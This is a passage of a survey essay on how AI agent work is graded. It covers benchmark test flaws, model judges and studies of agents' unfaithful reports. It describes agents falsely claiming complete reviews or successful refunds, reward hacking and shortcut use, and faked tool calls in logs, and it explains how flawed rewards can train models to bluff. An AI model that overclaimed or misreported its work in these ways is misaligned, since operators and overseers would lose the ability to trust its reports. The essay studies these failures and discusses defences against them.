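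One way to reduce false passes is to add conditions. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes CRMAgentBench, a Salesforce benchmark in which a run passes only if the agent used the right tools with the right arguments in the right order, reached the right final state, took no forbidden action and changed nothing else. This catches an agent that refunds the correct invoice but also alters another customer's record. But each added condition can also create false failures. If the benchmark requires the agent to look up the order before the customer, it fails an agent that looks up the customer first and gets an equally good result.

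A live shop has no prepared database to compare with. Somebody would have to work out the correct outcome for each request, which is most of the work the shop wanted the agent to do. Exact comparison is therefore mainly useful in tests before deployment, and afterwards on whatever sample of real cases staff have time to work through by hand.

### Running hidden tests on a code change

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code from before a fix and a description of the problem, then edits the code. The grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some check the new behaviour, and others check that the old features still work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, drawn from 12 projects, that people screened for unfair tests.

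Suppose the task is to stop a refund calculator from crashing on orders in yen. A hidden test might try a single order of ¥4,000, so code that handles only that amount correctly would pass. The test might also call the new function by the name the original developer gave it. If the task description never mentions that name, an agent that solves the problem but chooses another name will fail. Such problems are common because the developer usually wrote the tests to check one fix and had no reason to make them fair to other solutions.

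OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a 2026 audit that found both kinds of error on a large scale in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after concluding that design flaws and contamination (solutions leaking into training data) had made SWE-bench Verified uninformative. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

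The audit began with an automatic filter that read each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied how models had failed, repeating the investigation several times before a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view from the problem description, the tests and the original solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

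The table gives OpenAI's four kinds of defect, with invented examples from the yen task.

| Defect | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a function name that the prompt doesn't give | False failure |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require support for Korean won, which nobody mentioned | False failure |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only one amount | False pass |
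| Misleading prompt | The prompt says to round up, but the tests expect rounding down | False failure |

If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the top model, which scored 80.3 percent, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but not all. By the engineers' count, the model's passes on broken tasks make up at least 14.4 percent of the benchmark, but tasks in which the engineers named low coverage as the most common problem make up only 9.4 percent. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with other defects. It may have inferred the missing details from nearby code, guessed them, or remembered the original fix from its training data, but we can't tell which from the pass rate.

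The defects could account for at most about 30 points of the 57-point rise, and only if the earlier model failed every broken task and the later one passed them all.

The audit probably undercounts low-coverage tests. The close reviews covered only flagged tasks, and the filter selected these partly based on models' failures, so it could miss tests that pass incorrect solutions. The engineers also found low coverage more than twice as often as the AI agents did (9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent).

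### What maintainers would accept

A code change can pass sound tests and still be rejected by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. SWE-bench Verified includes tasks from all three projects.

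The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

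To measure how noisy reviewers' judgments were, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

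The size of the adjusted gap depends on the 68 percent acceptance rate for human changes, which METR treats as exact when calculating its error margins. The two published gaps imply an average automatic score of about 58 percent and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23 percent. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap would still be large across that range, at between about 16 and 30 points.

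Not all of these rejections mean the tests were wrong. Maintainers turned down some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those are plainly false passes. They turned down others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those are false passes depends on the outcome the operator has chosen. Someone who needs a quick fix for a private script may not care about style, but maintainers who have to work with the code for ten years will. But the rejections weren't all over small details. METR also applied a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human changes met that standard, while the models' scores were still only about half as high as their automatic scores.

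METR looked for false failures by showing the maintainers 31 changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change in one of the 27 tasks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could be nearly one in five.

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. There was weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic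 scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had led the field at release.

The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the 24-point difference can't be assumed to hold for current models. More recent evidence suggests that automatic scores still overstate what agents can do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, automatically checkable tasks. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google DeepMind, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. Both the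 tasks and the grader differ in these comparisons, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from grading.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade work that nobody has written tests for. It receives the task, the log or finished output, and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict, often with a score and a reason. An operator can use such a judge on live work at far lower cost than an expert. But the judge usually has only an account of what happened, and a fluent account of a failure can look much like an account of a success.

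In an August 2026 study by Quinn and colleagues, a judge with an ordinary hand-written rubric passed two failed τ-bench runs with high confidence. In one, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. In the other, the agent described the savings from downgrading some tickets but never made the change.

The researchers tried to improve the rubric by learning it from runs whose results τ-bench had already established. The judge first scored these runs. A language model then rewrote the rubric using the runs that the judge had got wrong and their true results. The program kept a new version only if, on a separate set of runs, it agreed with the true results at least as well as the best earlier rubric. The final rubric has five criteria, including whether the agent verified the order and whether its tool calls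 returned errors. The researchers then tested it on 62 new runs, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed.

| Judge | Failed runs it passed (of 52) | Successful runs it passed (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
| Hand-written rubric with four labelled examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| Learned rubric | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

The learned rubric reduced false passes from nine to six, which is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half. The difference also rests on three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a simulated shopping benchmark, false passes barely changed, from 23 to 22 out of 47.

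The table is more useful as a warning, because even with the learned rubric, six of the eight runs that the judge passed had failed. Most runs failed, so the most accurate method is to fail every run without reading it. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a judge can recognize success. The study used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, as both agent and judge, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest available judges err.

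Model judges can understate or overstate an agent's success rate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares several judges with expert labels on 292 runs by web agents, of which 32 percent had succeeded. When the general-purpose language models passed a run, they were right 77 to 89 percent of the time (their precision), but they passed only 35 to 65 percent of the runs that had succeeded (their recall). A judge with 80 percent precision and 50 percent recall would report a success rate of 20 percent, below the true 32 percent. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of written judgments, had 65 percent precision and 88 percent recall, which gives a reported success rate of 43 percent. An operator who switched from the first kind of judge to Kev-4B could therefore see the reported success rate double with no change in the agents' work.

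All the judges could detect when an agent was stuck in a loop, but none was good at detecting unintended side effects. At the standard threshold, Kev-4B flagged none of them. The set contained only 19 runs with side effects, too few to rank the judges on this, but a business concerned about its agent altering the wrong customer's record shouldn't rely on a model to detect it.

Judges miss failures partly because they respond to what an agent says about its own results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B gave higher failure scores to runs in which the agent admitted failing than to runs in which it claimed success, whether or not the run had actually failed, so an agent that reported a failure honestly would get a worse grade than one that hid the same failure.

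Telling a judge what to look for does not always help. The same paper tested judges on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, using a measure on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the judges were given a checklist explaining that an agent can't complete a task that requires changing data by only reading it, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but Llama's fell from 0.51 to 0.38. A purpose-built detector scored 0.95 on the same runs, so the logs contained the necessary evidence. These models are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better.

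*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further weaknesses to test for when a judge compares two logs. The judge may prefer the longer log even if the extra steps add nothing, and it may overlook a call to a nonexistent tool or a call with the wrong values. Overlooking wrong values is serious for a refund agent, because $40 and $400 look much the same in the middle of a long log.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, because a false pass puts a broken agent into service while a false failure "merely costs a retry". That is reasonable in a simulator, where the developer can reset the database, but in a live shop, retrying a refund that was wrongly marked as failed can pay the customer twice.

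### Work with no ready check

Some work, such as choosing a research direction, has no correct database or hidden test to check it against, and experts may disagree about whether it is any good. METR added tasks of this sort in the November 2026 update of its best-known measurement, the time horizon (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On the largely checkable tasks, the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

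The results on judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. But the models are improving here too. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

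METR had too few tasks of this kind to establish a reliable trend. The evaluation-design task also depends on the opinion of METR's staff about what would help their own research. This standard is sensible because they were the intended users, but another laboratory might have found a use for a design that METR turned down.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people mistake AI's weaker performance on such tasks for a lack of improvement. He points to a benchmark of legal tasks on which GPT-5.4 completed nothing in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent by November. This is compatible with METR's results, because a model can improve quickly and still be unusable today. An operator deciding this month whether to trust an agent's judgment needs to know its current level, and somebody still has to assess the work even if models are improving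 quickly.

Todd's examples also grade judgment in two ways. One is to measure agreement with experts. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compares models' scores with theirs. Todd extrapolates that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. This method counts every departure from the experts' view as an error, even where the experts are wrong, so it can't show that a model judges better than they do.

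The other way is to measure a consequence of good judgment. In one benchmark, models design experiments to work out, for example, how best to train a model for a particular task. A model with better research taste reaches the same performance with less computing power. No expert has to approve of the design, which avoids the problem of shared opinions. But the method works only where good judgment produces results quickly, so it wouldn't help grade the choice of a research programme that takes ten years to succeed or fail.

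### Validating a grader

An operator can test a grader before relying on it, much as it would test an agent. The first step is to write down the outcome, including what must stay unchanged and which actions the agent must never take. For the shop, the right amount goes to the right customer when the policy allows it, and the customer gets a polite refusal when it doesn't. The agent always checks the customer's identity and never changes anybody else's records. If the operator leaves out a requirement, the grader will pass runs that fail only that requirement.

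The next step is to run the grader on cases whose answers are already known. The shop could prepare a correct refund, a correct refusal, a run in which the agent did nothing, a $400 refund for a $40 lamp and a refund in two instalments. Its check would pass the $400 refund and fail the correct refusal, so an afternoon of testing would expose both flaws. For a model judge, *BabelJudge* and *trajectory-judge* suggest planting a single fault in a correct log, so that the operator knows what the judge should flag. The operator should also run the judge on the clean log, since a judge that flags everything would otherwise seem to catch every fault.

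Planted faults cover only the problems somebody thought of, so people also need to check real cases. The shop should draw one random sample from the requests its check passed and another from those it failed, because a sample of passes can't reveal false failures. Ideally, several reviewers would judge each case before seeing the grader's verdict, as OpenAI's engineers did. Mixing in some work known to be good, as METR did, shows how much the reviewers can be trusted.

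The operator should calculate the grader's false-pass and false-failure rates separately. *Catching One in Five* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested whether model judges rank answers as humans do, which doesn't reveal what the judges miss. With both error rates, the operator can also correct the measured success rate for the grader's mistakes.

A grader can score a result correctly and still give a misleading picture of the agent's ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent was asked for an efficient sorting procedure and told that a published optimum existed. The agent submitted the published answer, and the grader correctly gave it full marks, but the log contained no sign that the agent had searched for a solution itself. The result is good for an operator who just needs the procedure, but it is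 poor evidence that the agent could solve a similar problem with no published answer.

To find such cases, Shao and colleagues check the log, the submission and the grader's record to see whether the task exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether using it earned credit. Where possible, they compare the score with one earned without the shortcut. In an audit of 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks, they found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67 percent of the logs from one science benchmark. Where they could compare scores, the shortcuts raised them by 0.45 to 1.00. Those comparisons cover only cases where the auditors had already found a shortcut, so they don't measure how inflated benchmark scores are in general.

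According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff flag suspicious runs by keyword search, with language models and by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. Staff also check whether the model ran out of tokens, because a failure at the token limit may not reflect the agent's ability. A full evaluation, including the runs, usually takes at least one to two weeks. An operator should repeat at least part of the validation whenever the agent, the task or the grader changes, because a new model may find a shortcut that the old one did not.

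Finally, the grader's error rate has to be lower than the failure rate it is used to measure. In January notes on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) considered measuring the tasks that models complete 99 percent of the time. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken or mislabelled. If faulty tasks capped every score at 98 percent, even a perfect model could not reach 99. Similarly, if the shop's check wrongly rejected 2 percent of correct refunds, a flawless agent would score 98 percent, too low to show that it handles 99 percent of refunds correctly.

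## Why an agent's own report is not evidence of the outcome

The easiest way to grade a run is to accept the agent's own report. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, observe that in the most widely used agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent says it has finished. The next step builds on that claim. The invented shop would make the same mistake if it accepted its agent's count of 940 resolved refund requests, at least 80 of which failed the database check.

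### Work, success and truth

An operator reading an agent's report needs to know whether the agent did the work, whether the work succeeded and whether the report is truthful. Any one of these can be false even when the other two are true.

| The lamp refund | Required work done | Right outcome | True report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips the identity check, refunds the right person and reports that it skipped the check | No | Yes | Yes |
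| The agent follows every step, the bank rejects the payment and the agent reports the rejection | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent follows every step and $40 arrives, but the agent reports a refund of $400 | Yes | Yes | No |

A false report can cause problems even when the work itself succeeded, because other people and agents rely on the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that correctly created four to-do files but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong total went into the project's records, so somebody had to correct it there as well as in the conversation.

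An overclaim is an agent's claim to have done or completed work when its own log shows it did not. You can find one by comparing the report with the log. A false success is a claim of completion that the actual outcome contradicts, so finding one requires checking that outcome. Suppose the payment system accepts the agent's refund order, the agent reports the refund as complete, and the payment bounces a week later. That is a false success, even though the agent did everything it claimed to have done. Neither term implies that the agent meant to deceive.

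### Claiming a complete review

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaims with OverclaimBench, a set of tests they published in September. In each of its five scenarios, an agent receives a collection of files and has to write a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review cloud infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next round of work (519). The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection and kept every collection small enough for each commercial model to handle at once, so those agents could have read everything. In their instructions, the researchers asked the agents to report the scope of their review and put no pressure on them to lie.

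Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code.

The test of whether an agent had read a file was deliberately lenient. A program found the lines that appear in only one file, and a file counted as touched if any of its unique lines appeared in a tool result the agent received. A keyword search that returned one such line was enough, and so was a line read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started. Seeing the file's name was not enough. An agent that read one unique line of every file and claimed to have read them all in full would therefore not be labeled as overclaiming.

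When a run missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap, failed to mention it or claimed a complete review.

| Result | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap disclosed | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
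| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 58.2% |

Reviews were incomplete in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same developer were no more likely to be honest about an incomplete review.

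Some of the claims were blatantly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Others were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. Agents were sometimes candid, as when Claude Opus 5 reported in one proof review that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap in its report was 113 unread proofs.

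Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. Agents reported 83 percent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2 percent when they had not, so the misses came mainly from incomplete reading, not from the false claims. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review let readers know that someone still had to look, but they missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot.

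In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 50 to 70 percent. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the number of those that were misleading from 276 to 183, even though the misleading share rose from 81 to 94 percent. An operator would be better off with delegation, but still couldn't trust an agent's account of what it had read.

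These rates don't apply to agent reports in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. But the lenient test also misses a lot of skimming. Among the runs that touched every file, 18 percent read less than half of the lines.

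### Reports from real coding sessions

In November, Yang and colleagues published a study of false claims in ordinary work. They randomly sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of the reports (37.24 percent), they found at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that the agent's records contradicted or did not fully support. They found three or more in 57 reports.

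One author labelled the claims and another checked the labels. They left some claims unresolved because the records were missing or ambiguous, so the true share in the sample could be higher. The developers had chosen to share their sessions on public projects, and agents working on companies' private code may do better or worse.

The researchers classified false claims using a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

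| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" when its record showed only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
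| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the old version |

These agents had often done real work. The one that sent its changes to the wrong place had merged the code correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to plug into, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The test passed, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Passing tests can make a report more convincing even when they have little to do with what the report claims.

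Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The minutes exclude users' reading and typing time but include finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been needed even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, though the broken software may have annoyed them as much as the false report did. The figures can't include the harm from false claims that nobody noticed, which could well be greater.

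### Reaching a goal and announcing it

Customer-service agents often announce success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 runs by eight models on a successor to τ-bench. In 45 percent of the failed airline runs and 47 percent of the failed retail runs, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not gone through. In most of the other failed runs, the agent admitted that it couldn't help, passed the customer to a person or left the result unclear.

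An agent's claim to have completed a task is easy to check in robotics, because software can compare the claim with the positions of objects. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. Claude Code announced completion in 82.1 percent of its failed runs, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9 percent. Counting Claude Code's announcements as successes would have put its success rate at about 95 percent, when it was actually about 70 percent.

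The agents often had the evidence they needed to recognize their failures. The researchers gave a fresh model the last camera images that each agent had received before falsely announcing success, and it recognized the failure in 70 percent of Claude Code's cases and 81 percent of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same one that had made the false announcement. The agents had usually announced success without taking another look.

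Agents can also reach a goal and fail to report it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models in simulated homes, where each agent saw only camera images and had to end with a report. They scored how often the agent reached the goal and how often it both reached the goal and reported it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 percent of runs. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4 percent, mostly because it kept going until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 more often made the opposite mistake of reporting something untrue. These models are now old, but the two scores are still useful because an agent that doesn't stop when it has finished needs a different fix from one that can't do the task.

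How often an agent falsely claims success also depends on the setting. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra running in Codex failed 20 of 75 attempts at robot tasks and claimed success in three of those 20. In RUIBench, the same model and software claimed success in 70.9 percent of its failures. Twenty failures are a small sample, and the tasks, tools and form of the final report all differed, so we can't tell why the rate of false claims was lower in CodeActionBench.

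Lyu and colleagues also counted runs that ended without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always because it reached a limit on time or tool calls. An agent can therefore have a low rate of false claims just because it rarely makes any claim.

### Why agents might overclaim

Suppose agents are asked to read 240 proofs, and during training a grader reads only their final reports. One agent reads all 240 and says so, while another reads one and submits the same report. Both receive the same reward, but the second agent needed far fewer steps. An agent that reads 100 proofs and reports that number may well receive less than either. Training on these rewards would reinforce the false report as much as the true one, and it would discourage agents from admitting that their work is incomplete.

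Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation and a second one, in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that agents always do what they report, training never teaches them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference shows up only when a real task is tedious. A better grader won't fix this if no training task leads agents to skip work.

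Their experiments don't test either explanation. They do cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, but this is one developer's account of one older model. Rewards can certainly be flawed. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI agents build training tasks automatically, some of the checkers they write give rewards that don't reflect whether a model met the requirements.

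The best causal evidence comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained small models under controlled rewards. In one task, the model decides whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which software can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. Every answer of "correct" earns a reward b, even when the program is buggy. An answer of "buggy" earns r if the program fails on the supplied input, and nothing otherwise.

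If the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model's failing inputs are valid with probability p, the honest answer earns p × r on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

p × r > b.

One of the models began with p = 0.735, so the reward for the honest answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. This rule predicted the results well. In seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, though some drifted that way before recovering. In six of the seven, the researchers also found a lower reward ratio at which every run ended in bluffing. On a logic task, they could still read the right answer from a bluffing model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had kept the information and stopped reporting it.

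These experiments show that rewarding a model for unchecked claims can teach it to bluff, but not that the leading developers' training does this. The researchers deliberately built the flaw into the reward, and their models gave a single verdict rather than a report on hours of work.

Bad incentives may not explain every false report. In the proof reviews, some agents restated a defective step correctly and then certified it, claiming to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the agents recognized a familiar argument and wrote out the version they expected. Such an agent could sincerely believe the proof was correct, but its claim to have checked every line would still be false.

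### Tying each claim to the log

An overclaim conflicts with the log, so one remedy is to link every claim to the entries that support it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that turns a log into a graph linking each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. In the refund example, "I verified the customer's identity" would link to the lookup and its result. If the agent never made the lookup, the reviewer would see that the claim had no supporting entries.

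Yang and colleagues tested whether software can find unsupported claims. Their FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report, check each one against the records and quote the relevant evidence. They compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims. The published rates imply the following counts for 2,356 labelled claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) |
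|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 |

FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.42 percent for the simple request. FaithDetector is accurate enough to help a reviewer, but it missed 63 unfaithful claims, about one in eight. It also raised some false alarms because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, although the installer normally creates it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the detector may share errors with their own labels, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

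Even a perfect detector of this kind would leave some problems. The log can show that the agent ordered a refund, but not that the money arrived. A report can also mislead without containing a false claim, as GPT-5.6-terra's did when it mentioned compiling files that the model hadn't read. And if developers punish false claims without rewarding useful ones, agents could learn to write vague reports. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any reporting score on three accounts of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to check that the accurate one scores highest.

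The log also has to be trustworthy. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it.

### Letting a separate check decide

An operator can also prevent the agent from deciding whether its own work is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a design in which an agent attempts each step within a fixed budget, and a separate check that the agent can't modify determines whether the step is done. If the step fails the check, the agent can try again until the budget runs out. They prove that the system can report a job as done only if a check has recorded a verdict for every step, and that nothing the agent claims about itself can change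 this.

The proof doesn't show that the checks are effective. When the authors tested the checks in their own published catalogue, they found 47 that could pass work when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing. Some would have passed an agent that deleted the file. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law report series it recognized, so an invented case in any other series passed.

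They also found checks that relied on a value supplied by the party being checked. The invented shop could easily make this mistake. If its agent can write "processed" in the refund record, the database check only reads the agent's own claim. The shop should get the refund's status from the payment company instead.

Repairing the checks helped less than it first seemed. The repaired checks rejected all 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work in the original test, but the authors had used the same test to guide the repairs. When they froze the checks and tried new kinds of damage, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3 percent of the damaged work.

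Some evidence suggests that independent checking reduces false announcements of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also covered telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. The agent falsely announced success in only 3 percent of failed telecom runs, compared with 45 percent in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and the paper calls for more tests to isolate the cause.

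Checking each step doesn't establish that the whole task succeeded, because a robot can grasp and release every block correctly and still build the wrong house. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and told the agent when a check failed. In 60 runs without the checks, 16 failed, and the agent announced success in 14 of those. With the checks, 16 failed, and the agent announced success in 13. When the system also retried failed actions automatically, 20 failed, and the agent announced success in 15.

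### Rewarding disclosure

A developer can also try to train the agent to admit what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which earns a separate reward based only on honesty. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn another for admitting it.

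This removes the main reason to hide a shortcut, but the model still has a reason to take one. The researchers hypothesize that such training will produce maximally honest confessions. A model can't confess to a failure it hasn't noticed, so the method might do little for a robot agent that doesn't look again before announcing success. During training, a grader still has to judge whether the confessions are honest, and the original problem could return if the grader can't see what the model did.

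*Honesty Is a Race* shows the risk of rewarding admissions too heavily. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the average reward for "buggy" at three times the reward for "correct", their two code models learned to find fault with good work and called only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs correct. An agent trained in a similar way might report gaps in a complete review, and the operator would waste time looking for them.

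Scoring an agent's report against the record would at least tie the reward to what happened. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) offers such a training task. The agent must report test results honestly, but the easy way to look finished violates a requirement, and the violation can be detected only from the record.

After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped, since nobody has tested the same models without it. But reading hundreds of files is tedious, not impossible, and a model that has learned to admit that a task can't be done may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

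## What pass or fail leaves out, and what logs add

An operator who can't rely on the agent's report could instead check the result and ignore how the agent reached it. Most agent benchmarks do this, marking each run as a pass or a fail and scoring the agent by the share of runs that pass. Evaluators disagree about whether this score is enough.

### The case for grading only the result

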